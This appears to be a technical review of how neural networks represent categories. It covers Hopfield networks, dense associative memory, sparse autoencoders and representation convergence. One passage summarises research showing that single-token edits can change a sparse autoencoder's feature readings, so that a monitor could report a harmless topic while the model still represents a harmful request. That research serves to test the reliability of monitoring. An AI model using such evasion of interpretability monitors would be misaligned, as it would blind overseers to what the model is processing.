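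In a larger simulation, Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 units, then flipped 28% of the values in one pattern. The network recovered the pattern completely.

The overlap m between the network's state and a pattern is the share of units that agree minus the share that disagree. Apart from a constant, the energy is −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps with all stored patterns. A state therefore has low energy if it closely resembles a stored pattern or its exact opposite.

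### Mixtures and overload

A state can also have low energy because it partly resembles several patterns. Suppose each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three random stored patterns. This mixture differs from the first pattern only where both of the others do, on a quarter of the units, so its overlap with each pattern is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Its energy is −3N/8, higher than the −N/2 of a single pattern, but the mixture can still be stable. A network that has stored a cat, a dog and a truck could therefore settle into a blend of all three.

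Storing too many patterns causes a different failure. When the network is in one pattern's state, the other patterns add noise to each unit's input. For K patterns and N units, the noise has a variance of about K/N, compared with a signal of 1. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in the 1980s that recall breaks down when K exceeds about 0.138N, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. At that load, the noise would initially flip only about 0.4% of the units. But each wrong unit disturbs the inputs of the others, and beyond the limit the errors spread. The network still has many stable states, but they no longer correspond to the stored patterns.

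The figure of 0.138 applies to the Hebbian rule and independent random patterns. Dehghani notes that other learning rules can store up to N patterns by some criteria.

### When examples merge into a prototype

The standard model is trained on clean patterns, but in *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021) supplied only noisy copies. Each of K prototypes, or "archetypes", has M examples. Each value in an example matches the prototype with probability (1 + r)/2, so r is the correlation between an example and its prototype. If r is 0.2, an example matches its prototype on 60% of the units on average. The researchers applied the Hebbian rule to all the examples together, without indicating which ones shared a prototype.

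Two examples of the same prototype have an average overlap of r², or 0.04 here. Suppose there is only one prototype, and a very large network starts at one of ten examples. That example contributes 1 to each unit's input, in the direction of the unit's current value, and the other nine together contribute at most 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 in the opposite direction. No unit flips, so the network has memorised the example.

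With 100 examples, the other 99 contribute 99 × 0.04 × 0.2 ≈ 0.8 on average, in the direction of the prototype, with a standard deviation of 0.4. At the first step, this flips about 30% of the units where the starting example differs from the prototype. The network's overlap with the prototype rises from 0.2 to about 0.44, which also increases its overlap with all the other examples. Their influence therefore grows, and the network moves away from the starting example towards the prototype.

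How close can it get? If the network starts at the prototype itself, every example has the same overlap with it, so each unit takes the value that most examples give it. The accuracy of this majority depends on

ρ = (1 − r²) / (M r²),

which compares the noise in the average of the examples with the signal. For r = 0.2 and M = 100, ρ is 0.96/4 = 0.24, and the majority is right on 98% of the units. For M = 10, ρ is 0.96/0.4 = 2.4, and the majority is right on only about 74%. In that case the network has a stable blend of the ten examples alongside the ten memorised examples, but the blend is a poor copy of the prototype.

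Agliari and colleagues describe the same sequence. With few examples, the network has a stable state for each one. With more examples, new stable states appear nearer the prototype and coexist with the old ones. Eventually only one stable state remains for each prototype. They calculate that the blend resembles the prototype more than it resembles its own examples once M exceeds (1 + r)/r, which is 6 for r = 0.2.

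### How many examples are enough

With many prototypes, the examples of one also disturb the recall of another. Alemanno, Aquaro and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Hebbian learning*, estimate that a prototype is stable if

(K/N) · (1 + (1 − r⁴)/(M r⁴)) + ρ < 1.

The r⁴ appears because each weight is built from products of two noisy values. Each product has a signal of r², so its noise variance divided by the squared signal is about 1/r⁴, and averaging over M examples divides this by M. If labels show which examples belong together, the network can average each unit's values before multiplying them, and the bracket becomes (1 + ρ)².

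With 10 examples and r = 0.2, ρ alone is 2.4, which is already above the limit of 1, so the condition fails even for a single prototype. With 100 examples and no labels, the condition becomes 7.24 K/N + 0.24 < 1, which gives a maximum of about 105 prototypes in a network of 1,000 units. With labels, the estimated maximum is 494, but the full calculation never gives more than 138.

The condition is only a rough guide, because it just requires a unit's average input to exceed the standard deviation of the noise, and at that boundary 16% of units would still flip the wrong way. For clean patterns, it would allow K to reach N, about seven times the true limit.

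Agliari and colleagues also made a more careful calculation for very noisy examples, letting r shrink towards zero while M, N and K grow. The overlap m with the prototype then satisfies

m = erf(m/√(2c)), where c = K/(N M r⁴),

and erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. The only solution is m = 0 unless c is below 2/π, or about 0.64. With K/N = 0.1 and r = 0.2, this means at least 98 examples per prototype, close to the rough estimate. Below the critical value of c, the overlap rises continuously from zero, so this is a second-order transition like the first split in a restricted Boltzmann machine. Simulations with up to 400 units agreed with the formula.

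A stable prototype saves a great deal of capacity. A network of 1,000 units can store 100 prototypes with 100 examples each, or 10,000 related patterns, whereas it could store only about 138 unrelated ones. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a trade-off, in which one stable state represents many related patterns but loses what distinguishes them.

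### Dense associative memory

A steeper energy function lets the network store many more patterns. Physicists studied such networks in the 1980s, and Krotov and Hopfield revived them in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). Instead of adding up squared overlaps, the energy adds up a higher power of them:

E = −Σ_μ F(Σᵢ ξ_i^μ s_i), with F(x) = xⁿ.

Setting n = 2 gives the ordinary Hopfield network. In general, a pattern's influence on the units grows as the (n − 1)th power of its overlap with the current state. If the state has an overlap of 0.6 with one pattern and 0.3 with another, the first has twice the influence of the second for n = 2, four times for n = 3, and about 500,000 times for n = 20. A larger n therefore greatly reduces the noise from other patterns, and the number of patterns the network can store grows as N^(n−1) instead of N.

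Mixtures also become less favourable as n increases. A mixture of three patterns that has an overlap of 0.5 with each has 75% of the energy depth of a single pattern when n = 2, but only 19% when n = 4.

But a network with a large capacity may still fail to recover a badly damaged pattern. According to *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), Demircigil and colleagues proved that dense memories can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with N, though for a fixed power the region of starting states from which the network reaches a pattern may shrink to nothing.

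Steepness also makes it harder to form prototypes from unlabelled examples. For n = 4, a second example with an overlap of 0.04 has an influence of only 0.04³, or 0.000064. A very large network therefore needs about 15,600 other examples to outweigh the one it starts from, compared with 25 for n = 2. Agliari, Albanese and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Hebbian neural networks*, saw this effect in simulations with ten prototypes of 784 units. As n increased, the network was less likely to move from an example to its prototype, unless it had more examples to learn from.

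Their condition for a stable prototype is

((n − 1)! K/N^(n−1)) · (1 + (1 − r^(2n))/(M r^(2n))) + ρ < 1,

where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers up to n − 1. When the network is near its full capacity, the number of examples needed grows as 1/r^(2n). With 1,000 units, n = 4 and r = 0.2, a million prototypes would require about 2,400 examples each. For only 100 prototypes, about 25 would make the prototypes stable, but each single example would be stable as well. A second paper titled *Dense Hebbian neural networks* (2022) covers learning with labels. Its noise terms depend on ρ instead of r^(2n), so the number of examples only has to grow as 1/r².

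These calculations assume replica symmetry, meaning that all copies of the system behave alike. Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues relaxed that assumption in *Unsupervised and Supervised learning by Dense Associative Memory under replica symmetry breaking* (2023). The learning threshold didn't change, and the capacity rose slightly.

### From shared features to whole digits

Krotov and Hopfield found that a steeper energy produced prototypes. This seems to contradict the result for unlabelled examples, but their network learned its memories instead of storing the training images. They trained 2,000 adjustable memories by backpropagation to classify the 60,000 labelled digits in MNIST, so each memory had to serve many images.

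For n = 2 or 3, many memories contribute to each decision, and most memories came to represent features that several digits share. For n = 20 or 30, only the best-matching memories have much influence, and most memories came to resemble whole digits, which the network constructed rather than copied from training images.

This result is evidence that the energy function affects whether a network represents a category by its parts or by its typical members. The network received the digit classes, so the result doesn't tell us whether categories can form without labels.

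### The adversarial experiment

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017; journal version 2018), Krotov and Hopfield then asked whether prototypes make a network harder to fool. They compared four networks, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, which each misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

For each test image and each network, the alteration followed the gradient towards the digit the network ranked second and stopped one step after the network's classification changed. This produced four sets of 10,000 altered images. For n = 2 and 3, the alterations looked like faint speckle. For n = 30, the image looked like a blend of two digits, or like one digit with a fainter one over it.

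Krotov and Hopfield then tested every network on every set of images. The network with n = 30 still correctly classified 97% of the images made with n = 2 or n = 3, but the networks with n = 2 and n = 3 often misclassified images made with n = 30. They consider these errors acceptable because a person might also misread a blend of two digits.

A second test started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as a digit with high confidence. With n = 2, the results still looked like noise to a person, but the network classified them with an average confidence of 98.5%. The networks with n = 20 and 30 gave the same images a confidence of about 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. When the test was run on the n = 30 network instead, the noise turned into recognisable digits.

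The 97% measures resistance to attacks generated using a different network. An attacker with access to the n = 30 network could still change its answer on almost every image. The claim that this requires a meaningful change to the image is based on how the images look, not on a test with human subjects. The networks were fully connected, without the convolutional layers common in image recognition.

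It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the steep function. When Krotov and Hopfield put steep functions into ordinary deep networks, the networks were more robust than standard ones but less robust than dense associative memories. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* suggests that the link between prototypes and robustness still needs investigation.

In a later doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), Thériault studies a teacher–student setting in which one dense Hopfield network generates data and another learns from them. Thériault derives an exact formula for the student's robustness to adversarial changes when its updates contain no randomness, and finds that the student can be either robust or vulnerable, depending on the regime in which it learns.

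### Diffusion models as associative memories

Generating an image with a diffusion model resembles recall in a Hopfield network, because both gradually turn a corrupted input into a clean one. *In search of dispersed memories* (Ambrogioni, 2024) argues that generative diffusion models are associative memory networks.

The connection is easiest to see for a model that fits its training images perfectly. Given a noisy image x, its best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images x_a, with weights proportional to

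exp(−|x − x_a|²/(2σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If all training images have the same length as lists of numbers, this is the same as weighting them by exp(x·x_a/σ²). The model is then a dense associative memory with an exponential function in place of xⁿ.

Suppose there are two training images, and the squared distance from x to the first is 2 less than to the second. When the noise level σ is 3, the weights are 53% and 47%, so the model's estimate is close to the average of the two images, much like a prototype. When σ is 0.5, the weights are 98% and 2%, and the estimate is nearly a copy of the first image. A perfectly fitted model therefore memorises its training images, and ends at one of them as the noise decreases.

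A diffusion model can generate new images only because its network departs from this formula. A plausible reason is that the network can't store every training image separately, so with enough data it has to represent what the images share, as the 2,000 memories in Krotov and Hopfield's network do. Adding examples is enough to turn memorised examples into a prototype in the ordinary Hopfield network, but under the exact formula it only adds images to memorise, so the analogy doesn't by itself explain how diffusion models generalise.

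### Random patterns and real images

The main objection to these results is that the networks are small and the data are unrealistic. Each category has exactly one prototype, the prototypes are random and unrelated, and noise affects every unit equally. In photographs of cats, the pixels vary together, and two cats can differ by much more than noise.

Agliari and colleagues reply in the 2021 paper that random patterns are a hard case because they can't be compressed, so a network that can handle them should also handle structured ones. Alemanno and colleagues' own tests suggest that it may not. With one prototype per class, formed from labelled images, their network correctly classified only about 75% of MNIST digits and 63% of the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. When they divided each class into subgroups and gave every subgroup a prototype, accuracy rose to about 95% and 84%. A class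 of real images, even images of a single handwritten digit, can therefore need several prototypes. The networks Krotov and Hopfield trained by backpropagation reached more than 98% on MNIST.

Other researchers have made the artificial data more realistic. In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), each example combines several features from a common set. Once the network has stored enough examples, combinations that it never stored become stable too. These new combinations are mathematically similar to the spurious mixtures. A blend of three patterns is an error if the patterns are a cat, a dog and a truck, but a correct generalisation if they are features that can occur together.

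*A mathematical analysis of hierarchical Hopfield models* (2026) describes a network with two layers, where the first recalls strokes and the second recalls concepts made of strokes. It proves conditions under which the network retrieves a concept from a noisy input, even if the first layer gets some of the strokes wrong. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues, 2026) changes the learning rule instead. The new rule corrects for the correlations expected among examples in general rather than those in the training set, which reduces overfitting when there are few examples.

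Thériault also trained dense associative memories on real data, with and without labels, and found that the weights learned by a small network correspond to saddle points of a larger one. At a saddle point the training error is flat, but it can still fall in some directions. An algorithm that starts with a small network and splits its units at these points made training much faster. These results bring the theory closer to practical training, but they don't show that modern image encoders or language models form their categories as stable states around prototypes.

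## How categories are represented inside the network, and how well they can be read

The weights of a Hopfield network determine its stable states, so in simple cases a researcher can calculate which categories the network has stored. Image encoders and language models are too complicated for this, so researchers assume that a category takes a particular form and search the representations for it. They then have to rule out the possibility that the search itself produced the result.

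### Units, directions, regions and trees

The simplest representation of a category is a single unit, like Le and colleagues' cat unit. More often, researchers look for a direction in activation space that can involve many units.

Some categories occupy regions that no single direction can isolate. If each cat is a point on a sheet of paper and the tabbies form a round patch in the middle, any straight line with all the tabbies on one side has other cats on that side too. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found a related case in language models, where the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, which takes two directions to describe.

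A network can also represent categories as a hierarchy of directions. The representation of a cat would then be the sum of a direction for animals, one that distinguishes mammals from other animals, and one that distinguishes cats from other mammals.

The search method limits what researchers can find. Testing units one at a time will miss a direction that involves hundreds of units, and a method designed to find separate directions will split a circular representation into pieces.

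### Units that respond to faces and places

Neuroscientists locate the face area in a person's brain by scanning the person while they look at faces and other pictures, then finding the regions that respond most to faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied this procedure to a network. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional image network, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without labels, using the Barlow Twins loss, which they count as contrastive although it doesn't directly push different images apart. A second network, trained with a loss that does push them apart, gave similar results but had fewer units selective for bodies.

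The researchers recorded every unit's response to grey pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects (288 of each) and to 144 scrambled pictures. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The trained units' preferences carried over to a second set of 400 colour pictures, but the untrained units' did not. One set of pictures is therefore not enough to establish what a unit responds to, because the sets may differ in simple properties, such as contrast, that even a random unit can respond to.

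To test whether the selective units matter for recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer to identify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among the probe's top five guesses for 61.5% of images. They then silenced the face units in every layer by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected classes fell by 53 percentage points on average, while silencing the scene units barely changed accuracy on those classes. The researchers chose the ten classes using half of the test images and measured the drop on the other half. Silencing random groups of units of the same size produced no such differences between classes.

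The classes worst affected by silencing the face units included several breeds of dog, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Silencing the word units mostly damaged the recognition of insects and of objects such as padlocks and wallets. The units' names are only approximate, since a "face unit" also helps to tell dogs apart. The experiment shows that the probe depended on these units, but the researchers didn't refit it after silencing them, and a new probe might recover some of the accuracy from other units.

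In the last test, Prince and colleagues compared the units with the brain responses of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. They predicted each brain area's responses from the matching units only, such as face units for face areas. They allowed only positive weights and favoured solutions with few of them. On 515 new photographs, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58 for one face area, 0.69 for a scene area, 0.48 for a body area and 0.28 for a word area. A network trained only to identify people's faces reached 0.32 for the same face area.

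With ordinary regression, which allows negative weights, scene units also predicted the face areas fairly well, because a negative weight can turn a preference for scenes into a preference against them. Without the restriction on the weights, a good fit would therefore not show which units correspond to which area.

*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, using the average responses of eight self-supervised ResNet-50 networks and 32 people to 40 kinds of picture. The correlation between network and brain was 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes. Without pictures of the preferred category, it was still 0.59 and 0.83. The units also shared several less obvious preferences with the brain. For example, face units preferred round objects and scene units angular ones.

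The human face area responds more to cartoon faces than to ordinary objects, but the face units did so in only one of the eight networks. In four, they responded more to the objects. Eyes alone did not produce a consistent preference either. The networks had learned a category that overlaps with the human category of faces but has different boundaries.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

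In a language model, researchers usually search for directions with a sparse autoencoder. They freeze the model, run text through it and collect its representation h at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). From h, the autoencoder computes a strength z for each entry in its dictionary, and then a copy ĥ of the representation:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c,

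where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each d is the direction of one entry, with length 1. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

averaged over all tokens. The second term is the penalty for using many entries, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate copy.

For example, let h contain a feature "French" at strength 2 and a perpendicular feature "question" at strength 0.1, and let λ be 0.4. If the dictionary has an entry for each, the loss is lowest when their estimated strengths are 1.8 and 0. The penalty removes the weak feature and shrinks the strong one by λ/2. Many newer designs, such as TopK, avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

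In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B's representations of 500 million tokens. Each representation has 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder's dictionary has 73,728 entries. That is too many entries to inspect by hand, so researchers give a second language model the passages in which an entry is most active and ask it to describe the entry. They score the description by how well it predicts where the entry is active in other text.

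### Feature splitting and absorption

An entry in the dictionary need not correspond to one feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described an early example in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained dictionaries of different sizes on one small language model. In a dictionary of 512 entries, one entry responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three entries replaced it, an effect called feature splitting. One responded mainly to the digits in such strings, one to the letters, and one to strings that encode ordinary text.

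Splitting is weak evidence that the network's categories are nested. We would expect it if they were, but a larger dictionary will also divide a smooth, uniform region into smaller pieces. Brill's percolation model offers one account of why the categories might be nested.

Feature absorption is a different problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an example from Chanin and colleagues. If a dictionary has one entry for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", the general entry may not activate on "lion".

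This happens because the loss function penalises the total strength of the active entries. Suppose the representation of "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for "lion". Two separate entries rebuild it perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions does the same with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" entry that includes the first letter, and a general "starts with L" entry that stays inactive for "lion". Anyone who used the general entry to find words starting with L would miss "lion".

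Absorption can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "lion" implies "starts with L" and "cat" implies "animal". More data shouldn't help, because the combined entry lowers the loss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than ones trained on 500 million.

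### The geometry of a hierarchy

Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a tree of concepts should look if concepts are directions. They studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next word, after a rescaling that evens out their spread. Changing the subject from mammals to birds should make bird words more likely without changing how likely animal words are in general. The step from "mammal" to "bird" should therefore be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and so should the step from "animal" to "mammal". In three dimensions, for example, the vectors could be

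animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0), bird = (2, 0, 1).

All three have the same first coordinate, and the other two coordinates distinguish the kinds of animal. Three sibling categories form the corners of a triangle, and four form the corners of a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues tested this pattern on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and found that the pattern held approximately.

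However, right angles alone are weak evidence. Suppose every word had a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, so that the vectors contained no information about meaning. The average of any 100 words would have a squared length of 1/100, and its dot product with the average of any 20 of those words would also be 1/100. The difference between the two averages would therefore be perpendicular to the large group's average, even if both groups were arbitrary. A more demanding test is whether a concept's vector fits words that were not used to estimate it. Park and colleagues also ran such a test, and the left-out words fitted better than random words.

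*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this kind of geometry to statistics about which words occur together. This would fit the random hierarchy model, where a learner can find hidden categories by grouping strings with the same neighbours.

A standard sparse autoencoder has no place for such a tree, because its dictionary is a flat list. The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025 and named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts the entries in order. The first 1,000 entries might have to rebuild the representation as well as they can by themselves, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000, and the loss adds up the errors:

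loss = |h − ĥ₁₀₀₀|² + |h − ĥ₄₀₀₀|² + |h − ĥ₁₆₀₀₀|².

Broad features are useful more often, so they tend to fill the early places. Suppose "starts with L" is in the first group and "lion" is in the last. If "starts with L" does not activate on "lion", the error is 2 instead of 1 in both the first and second groups, so absorption now adds error.

In a test on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design recovered slightly more medium-frequency features than similar designs but missed some of the most frequent ones. The features in the data occurred independently of each other, so the test doesn't show how well the design recovers a hierarchy.

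### Whether small changes to the text alter the reading

If an autoencoder gives a strange reading, the cause may be the network's categories or the autoencoder itself. Janini and Cichy measured the units directly, so the weak response to cartoon faces comes from the network. Absorption comes from the autoencoder, because in the "lion" example a linear probe on the same representation would still detect that the word starts with L.

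Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two in an experiment. They took existing autoencoders for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B and searched for changes to a single token of a short text that would alter the reported features as much as possible. There were four scenarios:

| | No second text | An unrelated text as the target |
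|---|---|---|
| All active features | Make them differ from the original ones | Make them resemble those of the target |
| One chosen feature | Switch it on or off | Switch it on or off to match the target |

The main results are for Gemma2-9B, with harmful requests as the original texts and harmless ones as the targets. In the first scenario, only 20% to 30% of the original features remained among the most active. In the second, the overlap with the unrelated text nearly doubled. Attempts to change a single feature succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, and attempts to switch one off succeeded for about 90%. The only attempts that consistently failed were those to switch on features with the lowest readings for the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these features never activate for any text.

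Li and colleagues checked whether the model itself had changed by fitting linear probes to its representations. Each probe tested for one broad property, such as whether a headline is about business. Across the three models and four datasets, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the change, and usually less than 2.5 points. Li and colleagues also read the models' summaries of the texts, which sometimes differed but rarely reflected the new token.

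This is good evidence that the model retained the broad topic while the autoencoder's reading changed greatly. Some of that change may have been correct, because a new word can change the details of a text, which an accurate reading should reflect. The overlap measure also gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strong one. Some of the instability occurs even without an adversary, since replacing a word with an ordinary synonym reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%, although it never switched any of the individually chosen features on or off.

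Li and colleagues suggest using such tests to filter out unreliable features, and say their results are not an argument against sparse autoencoders. But the fault matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model, wherever it lies, because a person could alter a request so that the monitor reports a harmless topic while the model still represents the harmful one.

### Different seeds, different features

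Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn many different entries if they start from different random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. This suggests that the entries are not simply the network's features, because if they were, both autoencoders should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two such autoencoders one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the directions that detect the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the directions that rebuild it. Only 42% of 32,768 entries were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

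Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders from nine random seeds and found that about 35% of one autoencoder's dictionary entries appeared in none of the others. Many of these entries had clear descriptions, so a single run probably misses some meaningful features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the representations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

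Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, defend the method on two grounds. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry reappeared. Most entries recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and the average was about 75%. (This is not directly comparable with the lower figures, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries share more entries.)

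Removing the stable entries damaged the rebuilt representation and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were active less often and mostly responded to the form of the text. The descriptions of 39% of the unstable entries mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% of the stable ones.

Second, they argue that unstable entries from different seeds can describe the same structure in different ways. For example, one autoencoder might cover the circle of weekdays with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both describe the same plane, but their nearest directions are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so they would share no entries at a threshold of 0.7.

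Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by one run's unstable entries approximated the entries of other runs. But this space effectively filled about 60% of the dimensions, and two spaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. The result is more convincing alongside their artificial example, in which the autoencoders recovered the correct space but not the individual features.

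Autoencoders trained on more data also have more entries in common. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matching entries rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, though even the smallest amount of data was enough to rebuild the representations nearly as well. They also proved that the entries of two autoencoders converge as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that only one set of directions is best. For the circle, more than one set is best, so more data alone would not make the two autoencoders agree.

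### Good scores for random directions and random networks

Researchers can't check a real network's features against a correct list, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial representations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries, accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all frequent ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct representations fairly well without recovering most of the directions they were built from.

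The artificial problem may be harder than the real one. With 20 random directions of equal strength active in 100 dimensions, the interference in each reading is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45, of the signal. With 160 active directions in 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26. Even so, when all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200.

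Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted changes to what the model represents, compared with 0.72. One version was less random than it sounds, because training could move its directions until their cosine with the random starting direction fell to 0.8. That leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which is enough for training to add a good deal of information.

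In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The descriptions were often about equally good for both. When they gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the descriptions scored near chance, so the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure.

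A random network still passes on the structure of its input. If each word has its own vector, a random layer turns it into another distinctive vector, so an autoencoder entry that responds to a single word will have an accurate description. The autoencoder would then capture the representations correctly, but the category would come from the text rather than from anything the network had learned.

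A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones: entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in random models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that found clearer differences, including a study of chess-playing networks where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend comparing every result with a random network, as Prince and colleagues did for their selective units.

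### Maps that show clusters that aren't there

Articles about representations often include a map in which each input is a dot and the categories form coloured clusters. Researchers usually make these maps with t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, or with UMAP, from 2018. Both methods can show clusters that don't exist in the data.

To make a map, t-SNE first calculates how strongly each point i counts every other point j as a neighbour:

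p(j|i) ∝ exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / (2σ_i²)).

The width σ_i differs from point to point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then moves the dots around the page until their closeness matches the similarities computed with these widths as well as possible. UMAP works from a graph of nearest neighbours and also adjusts the scale around each point.

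This adjustment hides how dense the data are. If one group's points are 1 apart and another's are 10 apart, the widths also differ by a factor of 10, so the neighbour values are identical and the two groups appear the same size. The distances between islands are also unreliable, because the neighbour values are close to zero whether points are far apart or very far apart.

False clusters appear most easily when the perplexity is low. Even in pure noise, some points are closer together by chance, and a map that preserves only the two or three nearest neighbours will pull them into clumps. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson sampled 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map appeared to show distinct clusters.

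In the collapse pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe, the categories are all equally far apart. A flat map cannot show eight categories this way without distortion, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another.

Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the original space. A well-separated category should therefore appear as an island on the map, but islands can also appear without well-separated categories. To check an island, researchers can repeat the map with other settings, or shuffle each dimension separately across the inputs, which destroys any clusters that depend on combinations of dimensions. If the islands still appear after shuffling, they are not evidence of such clusters. Researchers can avoid the problem by applying the clustering measures from the first section to the original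 representations.

Principal component analysis is safer in this respect because it projects the points straight onto the page, which can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it. Prince and colleagues used this method for one of their maps, where pictures of faces, buildings and bodies form separate groups. The gaps between these groups must also exist in the network's representations.

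## Whether different networks and people arrive at the same categories

Comparing the categories that different networks and people form can help show where categories come from. If categories come from the data, or from the world that produced the data, separately trained networks should arrive at the same ones, and so should people. If they depend on a network's design or its random starting weights, there is no reason to expect separate networks to form the same categories. But agreement can also have a less interesting cause, such as training on the same web pages.

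### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks become more alike as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training task or kind of data. They think the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

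The mathematical version of the argument describes an idealised world made up of separate events. Each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations that occurred close together in time, and learns to tell them from random pairs. In its best solution, the dot product of two representations equals, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

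PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If events a and b each make up 10% of all observations, and 4% of the pairs consist of a followed by b, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.04/0.01), or 1.39. These are the probabilities of the events themselves, so they are the same whether the events are shown in images or described in sentences. A learner that sees only images and one that reads only sentences therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

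Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They built one map of colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs, and others from how language models represent colour words. All the maps roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people.

However, the proof doesn't hold when sensors lose information, as most do. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph can show. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share would limit how far their representations can agree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection applies to the wording of the hypothesis, but researchers can still test whether the tables of similarities become more alike.

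### Shared neighbours and global similarity

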